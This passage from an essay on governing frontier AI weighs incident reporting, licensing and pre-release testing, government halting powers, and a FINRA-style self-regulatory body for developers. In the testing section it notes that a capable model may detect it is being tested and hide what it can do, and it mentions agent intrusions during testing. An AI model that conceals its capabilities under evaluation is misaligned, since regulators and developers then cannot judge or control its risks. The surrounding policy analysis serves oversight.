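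A penalty also requires someone to know about the incident. OpenAI had made only 27 of the 80-odd incidents public, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays an NBC report on California's complaint. Australia has since accepted a recommendation to make developers report such incidents immediately to a regulator that can punish them, and plans to legislate next year (Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*). OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

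### Rules that act before the harm

When penalties imposed after the harm fail, governments can still regulate the activity itself. They can require a licence to train or release a powerful model, demand tests first, and keep the power to halt a system that looks dangerous.

Such rules avoid the problem of penalties too large to pay. A fine for breaking a rule only has to exceed what the company gains by breaking it, whereas a fine for harm has to reflect the size of the harm. Suppose a developer would make $1 billion by releasing a model three months early, before finishing the required tests. A $1.5 billion fine would deter the developer if it were sure to be caught, and a public release is hard to hide. The same fine would work whether the model could cause a $5 trillion cyberattack or kill everyone. The regulator could collect it the next month, while the courts are still open and the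 company can still pay.

The difficulty then lies in the tests, and Häggström gives three reasons to distrust the ones developers use now. Testers cannot try every situation a model will meet. A capable model may detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Testers also have to run the model before they know whether it is safe to run. The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates this last danger, because it happened during a test, and one of the models involved was never meant for release. A licence that applied only to public releases would have come too late, so the rules would have to cover training and internal testing too.

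Passing these tests is only weak evidence that a model is safe, but failing them is good evidence that it is dangerous, and a regulator that stopped every model that failed would prevent some disasters. Häggström's conclusion that the tests fundamentally do not work therefore goes too far if he means they are useless. Weil's criticism is more troubling. He points out that regulation is good at making companies adopt known safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. He thinks the only rule that could ensure safety is a worldwide ban on models above a certain level of capability.

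The US government already has some power to halt a model, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. Nolan reports that it also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of a model, and that it has published few rules for such decisions. To work, a halt has to come before anyone steals or publishes the weights. A company might restrain itself more if it knew in advance what would trigger a halt.

#### Self-regulation under supervision

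Thomas proposes borrowing an institution from finance, though not from banking. American stockbrokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for its more than 3,000 member firms and can fine, suspend or expel from the business those that break them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, and members can appeal to the commission and then to the courts. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the commission has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes often take a few months, much less time than an act of Congress.

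For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join a similar organisation. Thomas would build it from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes every major American developer except xAI. Members would each have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors, and their fees would pay for expert staff. If a model scored above a set limit on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. If the developer released the model without them, the organisation could suspend the model and fine the developer.

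The main advantage is that membership would be compulsory, so an executive could no longer justify skipping the tests by saying that an American rival would skip them anyway. The belief that rivals would do so did the most to weaken the effect of shared fate. Members could also agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law.

Financial self-regulation has a mixed record. In 1994 two economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided prices ending in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. The dealers' own organisation was supposed to police them. Bernard Madoff ran the largest known investment fraud for decades while his brokerage firm belonged to FINRA or its predecessor, and he had been chairman of Nasdaq. The brokerage arms of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were also members, although FINRA's job was mainly to protect their customers,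 not to limit the parent companies' bets on mortgages.

The odd-eighths scandal is the most worrying precedent for AI because it involved competitors acting together at the public's expense. A dozen developers with permission to coordinate could agree on tests they all expected to pass. Thomas would guard against this with strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He also thinks an agency could watch a dozen companies much more closely than 3,000. But he acknowledges in *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* that many details of the proposal remain unspecified.

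He counts finance's long history of scandals as an advantage, since a new organisation could learn from it. The commission required more public representation on the governing board after the odd-eighths affair, and FINRA set up a whistleblower office after Madoff. But those reforms came after the failures, when investors could still recover some of their money. An AI organisation that learned this way could improve its rules after a cyberattack, and perhaps after a pandemic. To prevent extinction, it would have to get the most important rules right the first time, or learn enough from near misses, which its members might prefer not to report.
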